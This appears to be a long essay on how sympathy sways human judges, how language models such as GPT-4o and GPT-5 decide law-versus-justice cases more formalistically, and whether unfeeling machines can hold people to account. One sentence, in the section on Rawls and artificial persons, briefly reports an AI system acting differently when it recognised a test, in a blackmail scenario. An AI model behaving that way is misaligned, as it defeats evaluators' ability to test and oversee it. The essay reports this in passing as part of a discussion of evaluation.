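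Wistrich and colleagues tested about 1,800 judges in the United States and Canada to find out whether they really do set their feelings aside. In each of six experiments, the judges read the same legal problem but about different people. For example, a Peruvian man pastes a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the judge has to decide whether this counts as forging an identification card. Some judges read that he wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and others that a drug cartel had hired him to hunt down a thief. In five of the experiments, these percentages of judges ruled for the person:

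| Legal question | More sympathetic person | Less sympathetic person |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visa a forged identification card? | Father of a sick child: 56% | Cartel's hired killer: 40% |
| Can a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest excuse possession of marijuana? | Dying accountant: 84% | Unemployed 19-year-old on probation: 54% |
| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? | Student protester: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
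| Can bankruptcy cancel a debt that the borrower could not repay? | Daughter or son of a sick mother: 52% | Spring-break holidaymaker: 32% |
| Should the court exclude evidence from a random drug test? | Marijuana user: 56% | Heroin user: 45% |

The first gap is hard to defend legally, since both men did the same thing and the purpose of the forgery was not part of the offence. The gap for the drug test is less certain than the others (p = 0.08).

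Most of the disagreement among judges had nothing to do with sympathy. Two judges picked at random would disagree about the father's case 49% of the time, because 44% ruled against him. If one of them read about the killer instead, they would disagree only slightly more often, 51% of the time. But sympathy consistently pushed rulings in one direction, while the other differences among judges could help or hurt anyone.

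The law lets judges consider hardship and motive when they choose a sentence. Federal judges in the visa experiment also chose a sentence, and those who had called the act forgery gave the father an average of 5.2 months and the killer 7.9. As Wistrich and colleagues point out, sympathy also affected how the judges read the statute, though they could have confined it to the sentence. A tax authority could separate the two stages by using one process to decide whether a return is late and another to decide whether to reduce the penalty.

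Sympathy had less influence when judges had a reason to think about people outside the case. In versions of the strip-search case where the plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone subject to the policy, support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber hardly changed. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the judges were picturing other prisoners, who were less like the student. The evidence is only suggestive, because the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Any ruling by an AI system is a little like that group lawsuit, because the system may apply the same reasoning to thousands of people.

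The sixth experiment was more about loyalty than hardship. State judges set punitive damages against a manufacturer who had secretly dumped chemicals in a lake and poisoned a swimmer. The median award was $1 million if the manufacturer came from the judge's own state and $1.5 million if he came from a neighbouring one.

Judges' feelings can also come from outside the courtroom. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) examined every juvenile court decision in a US state between 1996 and 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. Black defendants received a disproportionate share of the extra time.

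ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* gives figures from an earlier version of the research. The average sentence, including probation, was 513 days, and an upset loss by Louisiana State University's football team added about 35 days, or 7%. The increase was 63 days when the team had been among the country's top ten. No theory of equity could defend those extra days, since the football result gave the judge no information about the child. The racial difference also suggests that a judge's bad mood does not affect all defendants equally.

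### A war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison between judges and a language model began with an experiment on US federal judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave the judges one of four versions of a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a precedent (an earlier decision on a similar question) either supported or contradicted the lower court's ruling.

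Precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, yet their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never the defendant's personal qualities. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The precedent was also deliberately weak, but *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports that a larger experiment with 299 judges from seven countries also found no effect of precedent.

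*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) found the opposite among 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same appeal. Precedent affected their decisions and sympathy did not. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither worked. The model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts on one model are not enough to show that.

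GPT-4o may also have been right to dismiss the sympathetic facts, because the experimenters chose personal qualities irrelevant to the appeal. A judge can ignore a defendant's charm and still care whether a rule would cause him undeserved hardship. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o resisted irrelevant appeals to sympathy, but little evidence of whether it could recognise a case for equity.

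Another argument in the summary is that judges are presumably better at judging than students, so their willingness to depart from precedent may reflect wisdom gained on the bench. Wistrich and colleagues' visa case is some evidence against this. The gap between the father and the killer was 13 percentage points among new judges and 16 among experienced ones, not a significant difference. If sympathy were a skill judges learn on the job, the gap should have been clearly larger among experienced judges.

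Posner offered a more convincing explanation of the model's formalism in a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Language models learn law largely from its "official story", the reasoning that judges publish. If judges are moved by sympathy but leave it out of their opinions, as they did in the war crimes experiment, a model will learn only the stated reasons. Law students also learn from published opinions, which may be why their answers were similar to the model's. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a model on more candid accounts of how judges decide.

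### A road accident and a cap on damages

Judges depart from the law for other reasons too. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The judges had to determine which state's law applied, using either a firm rule or a looser standard. Depending on the version of the case, the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the more sympathetic party was the injured person or the driver being sued.

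This time sympathy had no detectable effect, and the law had a weak effect at best. Klerman and Spamann noted in an earlier report that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to cap it. These judges may have thought the cap was unjust to any injured person, however likeable, or misunderstood which law applied.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5. It applied the correct law every time, while the judges did so about half the time. The judges would have scored about the same by tossing a coin between the two states' laws or, if the cap applied in half of the versions, by always awarding full compensation. Their score could therefore reflect either confusion or a settled belief that victims deserve full compensation.

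The model's accuracy is a serious advantage for litigants, because people plan and buy insurance on the assumption that courts will apply the law. But the result adds little to the comparison on sympathy, because sympathy didn't sway the human judges in this experiment either. A road accident may arouse weaker feelings than a war crime.

### Following the law or doing justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested equity more directly, with cases in which following a legal rule conflicted with justice. Its six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges.

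The human participants balanced the legal rule against justice, while the models largely followed whichever one the instructions named. When told to follow the law, the models mostly ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rule. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

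Some prompts made the models somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Katz and Zamir got this effect by asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. Much the same prompts had failed with GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal, which is further evidence that formalism is not fixed in a model's architecture.

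The bankruptcy case from *Heart Versus Head* illustrates the difference. A 29-year-old who has never earned more than the minimum wage finds a new job. She goes to Florida to look after her mother, who has cancer and no health insurance, even though her employer warns that she will be fired if she makes the trip. She charges $3,276 for travel and medicine to a new credit card, loses the job, and soon files for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can cancel debts, but not those obtained by fraud, and the bank says she knew she could never repay.

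Of the bankruptcy judges who read this version, 52% cancelled the debt, compared with 32% when the money had been spent on a spring-break holiday and drinks for friends. These judges were experts who decide such questions routinely, and more than half of the country's bankruptcy judges took part.

If a language model treated this case as the models treated Katz and Zamir's, its answer would depend on the instruction. If told to follow the law, it would refuse to cancel the daughter's debt if it found that she had borrowed money she knew she could not repay, and it would give the holidaymaker the same answer. If told to do what was just, it would probably cancel the daughter's debt and give little weight to the rule about fraud.

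A judge who balanced law and justice would consider that the purpose of the trip may be evidence about the fraud itself, because someone buying medicine in an emergency may sincerely hope to repay. Part of the 20-point gap between the two versions could therefore reflect good legal reasoning. The judge might also worry that banks will refuse credit to other poor people if courts forgive such debts. A formalist that dismissed the mother's illness as mere sentiment would miss the evidence about intent, and a model told only to be just might overlook the effect on other borrowers.

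GPT-4o was also rigid in Katz's experiments on contracts, described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. People sometimes gave up a right or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it described strict enforcement as morally as well as legally correct. A model that simply put the law first would probably have described the strict result as harsh but required.

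All of these comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released several generations since. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that newer models won't become less accurate about the law, but the road accident case did not test whether they have become better at weighing the law against hardship.

### Impartial or blind

Formalism protects people whom judges dislike. The armed robber had the same constitutional rights as the student, and the manufacturer from Wisconsin did no more damage than one from Minnesota. A judge who follows only the rule also can't add 35 days to a sentence because of a football match. Sympathy tends to help people who write a moving letter or resemble the official, and an impartial system would give people without those advantages the same treatment.

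Language models are also more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to choose sentences in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than those of 123 retired judges, so a defendant's punishment would depend less on which judge was available.

But such consistency can be fragile. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that reformatting a question about the meaning of a legal text could completely change a model's conclusion. The model's answers also matched people's judgments only weakly to moderately.

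Consistency is also different from fairness. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025) explains that a program can apply the same rule to everybody and still discriminate against a group or make bad predictions. When a thousand judges interpret a statute differently, appeal courts can see from the disagreement that something needs settling. A single model that misinterprets the statute repeats the same error in every case, so there is no disagreement to alert the courts.

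Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that judges need moral perception, which formal systems lack. By "moral perception" she means looking at and responding to other people in a way that recognises them as having minds and lives that matter. She takes the idea partly from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that seeing another person justly was an endless task. For example, a non-autistic parent may gradually learn to understand an autistic child's gestures that once seemed meaningless.

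On this view, a judge has to notice which facts matter as well as get the facts right, and meeting the person can change a first impression. An AI system works from data someone has already recorded, so it may never receive the detail that would have changed the decision. Van Grunsven also worries that a system trained on past rulings will repeat past ways of seeing people. Human judges change their minds as they get older, and younger judges replace them. Developers can retrain a model, but someone would have to decide which new values to give it.

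She acknowledges that judges often perceive people badly. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but employers won 92% of the court cases in its first ten years. This shows that a humane law and human judges don't guarantee that the people the law protects will win. The figure alone doesn't prove bias, because employers may have settled the cases they expected to lose.

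The experiments on judges raise a difficulty for the idea that people have to meet. The judges in *Heart Versus Head* felt enough sympathy to change their rulings after reading a few paragraphs. Meeting someone may reveal more facts, but it also gives an advantage to whoever is present over everyone who is not. None of these experiments tested whether judges who meet people become better at recognising real hardship. (Whether a judge must be able to stand in the defendant's place is a further question, about who has the standing to hold people to account.)

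The public seems to value both impartiality and understanding. *Heartless Rulez!* reports a survey experiment with 793 Swiss students, in which the impersonal application of rules and empathic understanding each affected whether they would accept AI in criminal courts. AI's lack of empathy especially put off students who cared more about contact with other people.

### Making room for mercy

Governments can remove mercy from a legal system without using a language model. Van Grunsven describes how the US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 took most discretion away from federal judges and replaced it with a grid so mechanical that officials wrote a simple computer program to apply it. Some liberal legislators had supported the law to stop judges from treating similar offenders differently. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. In the visa experiment, seven of the judges who ruled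 against the father gave him a sentence below the recommended minimum.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a more recent warning. For years, the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance over small errors, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. A parent who had received €10,000 and had underpaid their contribution by €200 could owe all of it back. A risk-scoring program helped select people for checks. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

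People were involved throughout. Officials sent the demands, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019 because it believed the law required it. Adding another person to the process would not have helped if they also thought the law left no choice. The Netherlands later added a hardship clause, which allows officials to depart from the rules when the result would be seriously unfair.

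The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022) that automation is making governments less forgiving of ordinary mistakes. When people misread a form or miss a deadline, a clerk at a counter could often fix the problem. She wants forms and programs designed for people with different abilities, and second chances for those who make honest mistakes, but she does not want officials to decide by emotion. Since 2018, French law has generally let people who make a first mistake in good faith correct it without a penalty.

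A rule like that suits a formalist machine well. The system can easily check whether a mistake is someone's first, and it doesn't need to feel sorry for anyone to apply the rule. Good faith is harder to check, but the authority could presume it unless there was evidence of deceit. But lawmakers must foresee the kind of case that deserves mercy. A second late return might come from a woman whose husband has dementia, and the rule for first mistakes would not cover her.

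A general hardship clause covers cases nobody foresaw. It also makes justice part of the law, so a model told to follow the law would at least have a legal reason to consider hardship. Katz and Zamir's results give some reason to doubt that a model would apply the clause well, because the models they tested were bad at balancing considerations, and precedents did little to change their answers. A model might read "special circumstances" so narrowly that it never found any, or it might treat the clause as an instruction to be kind and waive every penalty.

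More explicit standards could reduce both risks. The authority could require the system to list each hardship in the file, explain how it contributed to the delay, and compare the proposed penalty with those for people in similar situations. It could then test the system with pairs of letters. Mentioning the husband's dementia should sometimes change the result, and if it never does, the system is ignoring hardship. Making the letter more charming should not change the result. If it does, the system is vulnerable to the kind of distortion that sympathy caused in the judges' rulings.

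Tests with written files can't reveal a hardship that nobody wrote down. A right to a human hearing would help, because an official can ask the woman why she waited until March. But the law professor Andrea Roth, whom van Grunsven cites, warns of "false humanization", the mistaken belief that any human involvement makes a mechanical process humane. People tend to defer to computers, so an official who sees the recommended penalty first may do little more than approve it. The European Union's AI Act says a human must still make the final decision in court, but this gives little protection if that person rarely disagrees with the computer.

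Courts already use AI, mostly in a supporting role. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen trial judges in Pakistan, who used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. When these judges were suitably trained, a district with a typical number of them resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. A tax authority that saved time in this way could use some of it to hold hearings instead of making more decisions.

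For the hearing to matter, the official should record what the person says and reach a provisional view before seeing the system's recommendation. The official also needs the power to reduce the penalty and enough time to use it. The strip-search experiment suggests also asking the official whether everyone in the same position should get the same reduction. If the official says yes, the authority could look for others in that position who had not asked for a hearing and reopen their cases too.

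## Whether holding people to account requires a being that can feel

When a person conducts a hearing, they can find out things that nobody wrote down. Some philosophers and lawyers would want a person to conduct it even if a machine could find out as much and decide as well. They argue that only a being that has feelings, or only one that others could judge in turn, can hold people to account.

### Resentment and management

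In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand. It hurts just as much whether the person was trying to help or acted out of contempt, but only the contempt calls for resentment. Resenting the act means reacting to the person's ill will or indifference, and so treating him as someone who owes others a certain regard.

Strawson contrasts this with the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A psychiatrist may take this attitude towards a patient with severe delusions, and anyone may take it for a while towards an ordinary adult, perhaps because quarrelling with him is exhausting. Someone who takes it can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson adds that we can negotiate with someone we see only in this way, but not reason with him.

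A tax authority could take either attitude. Suppose one system sends the £100 penalty only when a model predicts that it will make the person more punctual. The woman in hospital would have to pay if fines had worked on her before, while a careless millionaire who ignores fines would not. Another system cancels the penalty if the taxpayer had a good reason for filing late. This system treats taxpayers as responsible, because the result depends on whether they disregarded the rule. HMRC's four-step test works the same way, and a computer could apply it without feeling anything. Strawson's distinction therefore doesn't by itself rule out machines holding people to account.

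A stronger claim in the same essay might show that holding people to account requires the capacity to feel. People demand goodwill from one another, and Strawson writes that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", meaning attitudes like indignation. If so, something incapable of these attitudes can't demand goodwill from anyone.

Later philosophers have loosened the link between holding someone to account and feeling resentment. R. Jay Wallace argued in 1994 that we can hold a person to a standard just by believing that resentment or indignation would be appropriate if he broke it. Gary Watson pointed out in 1987 that Gandhi and Martin Luther King confronted their oppressors without malice. A judge hearing her thousandth fraud case may also feel nothing, and her verdict still counts. But all of these people were capable of resentment, so the examples show only that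 people can hold someone to account without feeling resentful at the time. A defender of AI judges needs to show that a being incapable of resentment could do so too.

Resentment can also be understood as a protest against what a wrong implies, as Pamela Hieronymi argued in 2001. Suppose a colleague presents your work as his own and nobody objects. His action implies that people may treat you that way, and this claim stands until someone challenges it. By apologizing, he withdraws the claim, which is why an apology can end resentment when money alone cannot.

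A machine could convey a protest without itself protesting, as a printer does with a letter of complaint. Courts already rely on being able to express an attitude that the judge may not feel. In 1965, Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express a community's resentment and indignation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. He thought punishment expresses these attitudes by convention, so a guilty verdict condemns a fraudster even if the judge is bored. A £100 penalty for late filing hardly condemns anyone. If condemnation has to come from beings who can feel resentment or indignation, that is a reason to keep people in charge of fraud trials, but a much weaker reason to have them issue late-filing notices.

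### Whether judges need anger at all

The case for a judge who can feel indignation assumes that indignation is worth having, which Martha Nussbaum doubts. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that anger ordinarily includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this wish doesn't make sense.

If a man whose sister was killed by a drunk driver thinks the driver's suffering will somehow make up for her death, that is magical thinking. If he thinks the driver has humiliated his family and deserves humiliation in return, payback may work, but he is treating a death as a matter of status. Nussbaum thinks a reasonable person will soon turn to preventing other deaths, which may include prison if it deters people. She accepts one kind of anger, "Transition-Anger", which is the thought that something is outrageous and somebody should do something about it, with no wish for payback.

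Amia Srinivasan defends anger in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). She argues that anger need not aim at payback, since a woman whose friend has betrayed her may only want him to recognise what he did. She also distinguishes whether anger does any good from whether it fits the facts. Anger can make a victim's position worse and still be the right response to an injustice, provided the wrong is real and the anger is in proportion to it.

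Srinivasan compares anger to the appreciation of beauty. We can know from a guidebook that a painting is beautiful without being moved by it, and we can know that a law is unjust without getting angry about it. She thinks victims of injustice often suffer a second injustice, because they have to choose between hiding fitting anger and making their situation worse by showing it.

The emoji experiment gives each philosopher some support. Sending cheats a message replaced some punishment, as Srinivasan might expect, but only a small amount.

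If Nussbaum is right, justice loses nothing when a judge feels no anger, as long as the judge still takes wrongs seriously. Srinivasan's view implies a loss, because an unfeeling machine could at best know that a penalty was unjust, without appreciating the injustice. But her argument doesn't require whoever decides the case to appreciate it, since the victim and the public can. Her point about hiding anger applies more directly, because an appeals system that gave less weight to furious letters would force wrongly fined taxpayers to choose between showing their anger and improving their chances, whether or not the system could feel.

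### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that gives to charity, betrays people and behaves in every way like a moral agent, but never feels guilt or empathy. She argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are partial, real-life versions of it. Her argument about accountability has four main premises:

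1. Only a being that can act for moral reasons is accountable for what it does.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires caring about something.
3. Caring about others, and understanding what it means to hurt them, requires the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

It follows that algorithms are not accountable. Véliz argues for similar reasons that they are not autonomous. She considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and concludes that only self-government and responsiveness to reasons matter for moral agency. She thinks both depend on feeling.

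She admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise. It is reasonable to assume for now that they feel nothing, but some of her examples are out of date. In 2021, she wrote that people can program an algorithm but not persuade it, and that software which finds poor customers for low-quality colleges can't object to its job. Language models do change their answers in response to arguments, and Claude refused to help design features to addict children. Such refusals may come from training alone, without any caring, but the difference between machines and people is now harder to see in their behaviour.

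The premise about pain is more important. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would move for that reason. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a being can understand pain without having felt it. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

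Semler borrows a test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. For example, a system that understands why spending a week unconscious in hospital excuses a late return should be able to work out that spending a week beside an unconscious child might excuse one too. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

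Véliz accepts that people can empathise with the pain of childbirth without having given birth, though she thinks they must know what some pain is like. In her view, that experience makes other people's pain matter to them. To a machine that feels nothing, she argues, "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

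Semler agrees that action requires desires, but she defines a desire by its function of combining with beliefs to produce action. Hume gives her some support. He wrote that calm passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation", though he did not say that they involve no feeling.

The experiment with cash in envelopes also supports Semler to some extent, since it suggests that people can have a feeling without its usual effect. It is harder to show that something else could have that effect in a being with no feelings, and defining "desire" differently does not settle whether it could.

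Véliz also argues that programmers can only give machines stand-ins for moral reasons. A robot programmed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and no list of exceptions would cover every case. This is a good argument against relying on lists of rules, but developers don't write out a language model's judgments as a list. As Semler says in reply to a similar argument, the problem would be how people program machines, not the machines' lack of consciousness.

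Véliz also worries, like the critics who oppose making AI systems liable, that blaming algorithms would let the people behind them escape responsibility. This worry is a good reason to hold those people liable, but it is not evidence that algorithms can't be moral agents. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though the employees are moral agents.

Even if Véliz is right on every point, a machine that can't answer for its own conduct might still help hold people to account, as speed cameras do. To show that machines should not judge people, she would need the further premise that only those who are accountable themselves may judge others.

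### A sense of justice without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine without feelings could in principle be a person, although they don't think any present system is one. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people count as full members of society if they have two capacities. One is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. The other is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair principles of cooperation, apply them, and act because of them rather than merely in line with them.

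Understanding and applying principles are intellectual tasks, so the difficult part is acting from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls included this requirement. He worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and would stop if they became powerful enough. On this reading, these citizens lack reliability. A machine that kept to fair principles whether it was in the majority or the minority, and whether or not it could gain by breaking them, would have what Rawls was looking for. Developers could train a system to have this disposition, and researchers could test it by placing the same system in many simulated situations, which they can't do with a person.

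But someone can comply reliably without acting from principle. An official might gladly take bribes but have an auditor who always catches the money and sends it back. He would never profit from corruption, yet nobody would credit him with a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that software which blocks a system's forbidden actions could help give the system a sense of justice, but such software seems more like the auditor than a conscience.

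Their suggestion of looking inside the model is more promising, because it could show whether the principles influence its decisions. They acknowledge that behavioural tests alone can mislead, because a system may act differently if it recognises the test, as Claude often did in the blackmail scenario.

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) connects justice much more closely with feeling. Rawls argues that a sense of justice grows out of love and trust. Children whose parents love them come to love their parents, and feel guilty when they disobey. Later they feel guilty about letting down friends and colleagues, and eventually about treating strangers unjustly. Rawls writes that someone without a sense of justice would be "incapable of experiencing resentment and indignation", because both feelings involve the thought that somebody has done wrong.

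By itself, that remark doesn't exclude machines. Rawls claims that people without a sense of justice can't feel resentment, but it doesn't follow that anyone who can't feel resentment has no sense of justice. But he also treats guilt about injustice to strangers as a normal sign of a sense of justice, and he thinks people couldn't rid themselves of such feelings without also losing love and trust. A machine that never felt guilt would not fit this account of how a sense of justice develops.

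Another passage in the same book is more favourable to machines. Rawls concludes that bodily sensations, such as trembling or a tight stomach, are neither necessary nor sufficient for moral feelings. He distinguishes guilt from shame mainly by how people explain what they feel. Someone who feels guilty, for example, will say that she wronged another person. A language model can produce such an explanation. But Rawls has in mind an explanation that the speaker sincerely accepts, and critics of machine judges would deny that a model can be sincere.

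Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base their argument on Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), and expect that some of it would fail if it were based on his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice*. In the later book, Rawls wanted an account of citizens that people with very different religions and philosophies could share. They argue that such an account can't depend on a disputed theory of consciousness or emotion, which gives them a reply to Véliz, whose argument depends on one. But this doesn't refute the psychology of the earlier book, which they leave aside. Their conclusion is also about who counts as a person in politics, and most people who count as persons are not entitled to pass sentence on anyone.

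### Decisions that call for guilt

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines a machine that reasons well about morality and acts for moral reasons but feels nothing. She still thinks people should sometimes prefer a human decision-maker. Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), explains why by comparing a mechanic with a military commander.

A mechanic makes some moral decisions, such as whose car to repair first. A customer who unfairly ends up at the back of the queue may deserve compensation, but she doesn't need the mechanic to feel bad. By contrast, if a commander wrongly sends a soldier into a very dangerous battle without support, it isn't enough for the commander to decide better next time. Semler thinks the commander should feel the weight of what she did. Soldiers also need to trust one another and feel that they are in the same danger, which a machine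 can't do.

Semler makes a similar point about companies. After an oil spill, a company can pay for the damage and improve its safety procedures. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can even have the equivalent of guilt, in the form of an internal focus on its failures and a readiness to make amends. Semler accepts this but thinks people also want someone to feel bad about the spill. This is close to the "retribution gap" that Danaher described.

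She would also keep machines off juries. Jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and convicting a defendant is partly a way of blaming him. An artificial juror could not blame anyone in the full sense, and would never be in the defendant's position.

Semler is more convincing about commanders than about jurors. A commander may have to answer for a decision for years, and her guilt can matter to the soldiers' families. Jurors in Britain and the United States usually give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody calls them to account for an honest mistake. Knowing they might feel guilty may make jurors more careful, but a machine without that motive could make up for it by deciding better, and Semler already assumes that the machine decides well. Her case against artificial jurors therefore depends mostly on blame and on whether jurors could be in the defendant's place.

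By the same standards, a late-filing penalty looks more like the mechanic's work. The taxpayer doesn't need a relationship with the official, and she probably wants her £100 back more than she wants remorse. Deciding to prosecute her for fraud would be more like the commander's work. Semler claims only that people have a reason to prefer a human decision in such cases, not that they have a right to one.

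### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves. In a democracy, a juror and a defendant can each think that they might have been in the other's place. In their view, this makes the verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would allow robot jurors and judges only once the legal system has robot defendants.

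Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, connects its argument with feeling. He objects that a robot can't experience punishment as a human would. In his view, courts owe people a decision-maker who can understand "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need caused by losing benefits. He also quotes the article's claim that role-reversibility has value even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

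Human judges do not always satisfy this principle. A judge who decides asylum claims, for example, may be a citizen whom no court could deport. Either asylum hearings already violate the principle, or the judge only needs to live under the law in general. In the second case, the principle has more to do with belonging to the political community than with knowing what a particular penalty feels like.

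*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. One such end could be to stop rulers from imposing burdens they will never bear. Members of Parliament who set a fixed penalty for late tax returns may have to pay it themselves, even when a computer sends the notices. The safeguard is weaker when a statute leaves the result to discretion, because the decision-maker then determines much of the burden.

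Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. A computer can reduce a penalty by applying a rule about first mistakes. Their claim is more plausible if mercy means sparing someone because the decision-maker might need the same treatment. But the woman in hospital could benefit from a lower penalty even if nobody had shown her mercy in this sense.

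Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI could have the same authority as human law, even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. One reason for doubt is what Avery calls a "first-person deficit". When the rules don't settle a case, a judge has to choose between conflicting principles. On this view, the judge must treat certain reasons as binding, stand behind them, and accept criticism for relying on them, and an AI system can only imitate such a judgment because it lacks the point of view of its own that this requires.

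Avery uses John Searle's thought experiment to show the difference between imitation and understanding. A man in a sealed room answers notes in Chinese by following an English rulebook, so people outside think he understands Chinese, although he doesn't. Avery also considers Daniel Dennett's suggestion that human consciousness may be an illusion, in which case AI's lack of it might matter less. He replies that people at least treat reasons as their own and accept blame, whereas the AI systems he has used don't claim to. This reply is weak, since a developer could easily train a system to make that claim.

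The argument also applies mainly to difficult cases. Nobody needs a point of view to establish that a return arrived after 31 January, but deciding whether a husband's dementia is a "special circumstance" involves a real choice. And some lawmaking bodies have no single point of view. Members of Parliament often disagree about the reasons for a statute, yet the statute binds everyone. Avery could reply that each member has a point of view and can take part in the debate.

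That reply would fit his other main argument, that law depends on people deliberating together. He imagines a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. An AI system might process what she says and reach the correct result, but by holding a hearing, the court also promises her that a person will listen, explain how her arguments counted, and take responsibility for the decision.

A human judge can keep that promise while using AI. Avery describes how Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, included ChatGPT's summary of an area of law in a judgment. Birss said he already knew what the answer should be, so he could check the summary and adopt it as his own.

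### What people accept from machines

Many people share these doubts about machines. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions had good results. Statistical analysis linked this dislike to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. The dislike was hard to eliminate, though limiting the machine to giving advice showed some promise, as did presenting it as more expert or more capable of feeling. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the participants had never used a modern chatbot.

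In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than similar proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain the gap better than doubts about whether the judge understood the person's perspective. That counts against the idea that people mainly want a judge who can feel.

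The Swiss students mentioned earlier did care about empathic understanding, so the reasons may differ between countries or kinds of case. Empathy may seem more important in criminal courts, which the Swiss survey asked about, than in a dispute over money.

People judge machines more favourably when they see only the machines' answers. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults compared explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Not knowing that GPT-4 had written some, they rated those more highly than the human ones on most measures. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, people could usually tell which. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of a professional ethicist who writes a newspaper column.

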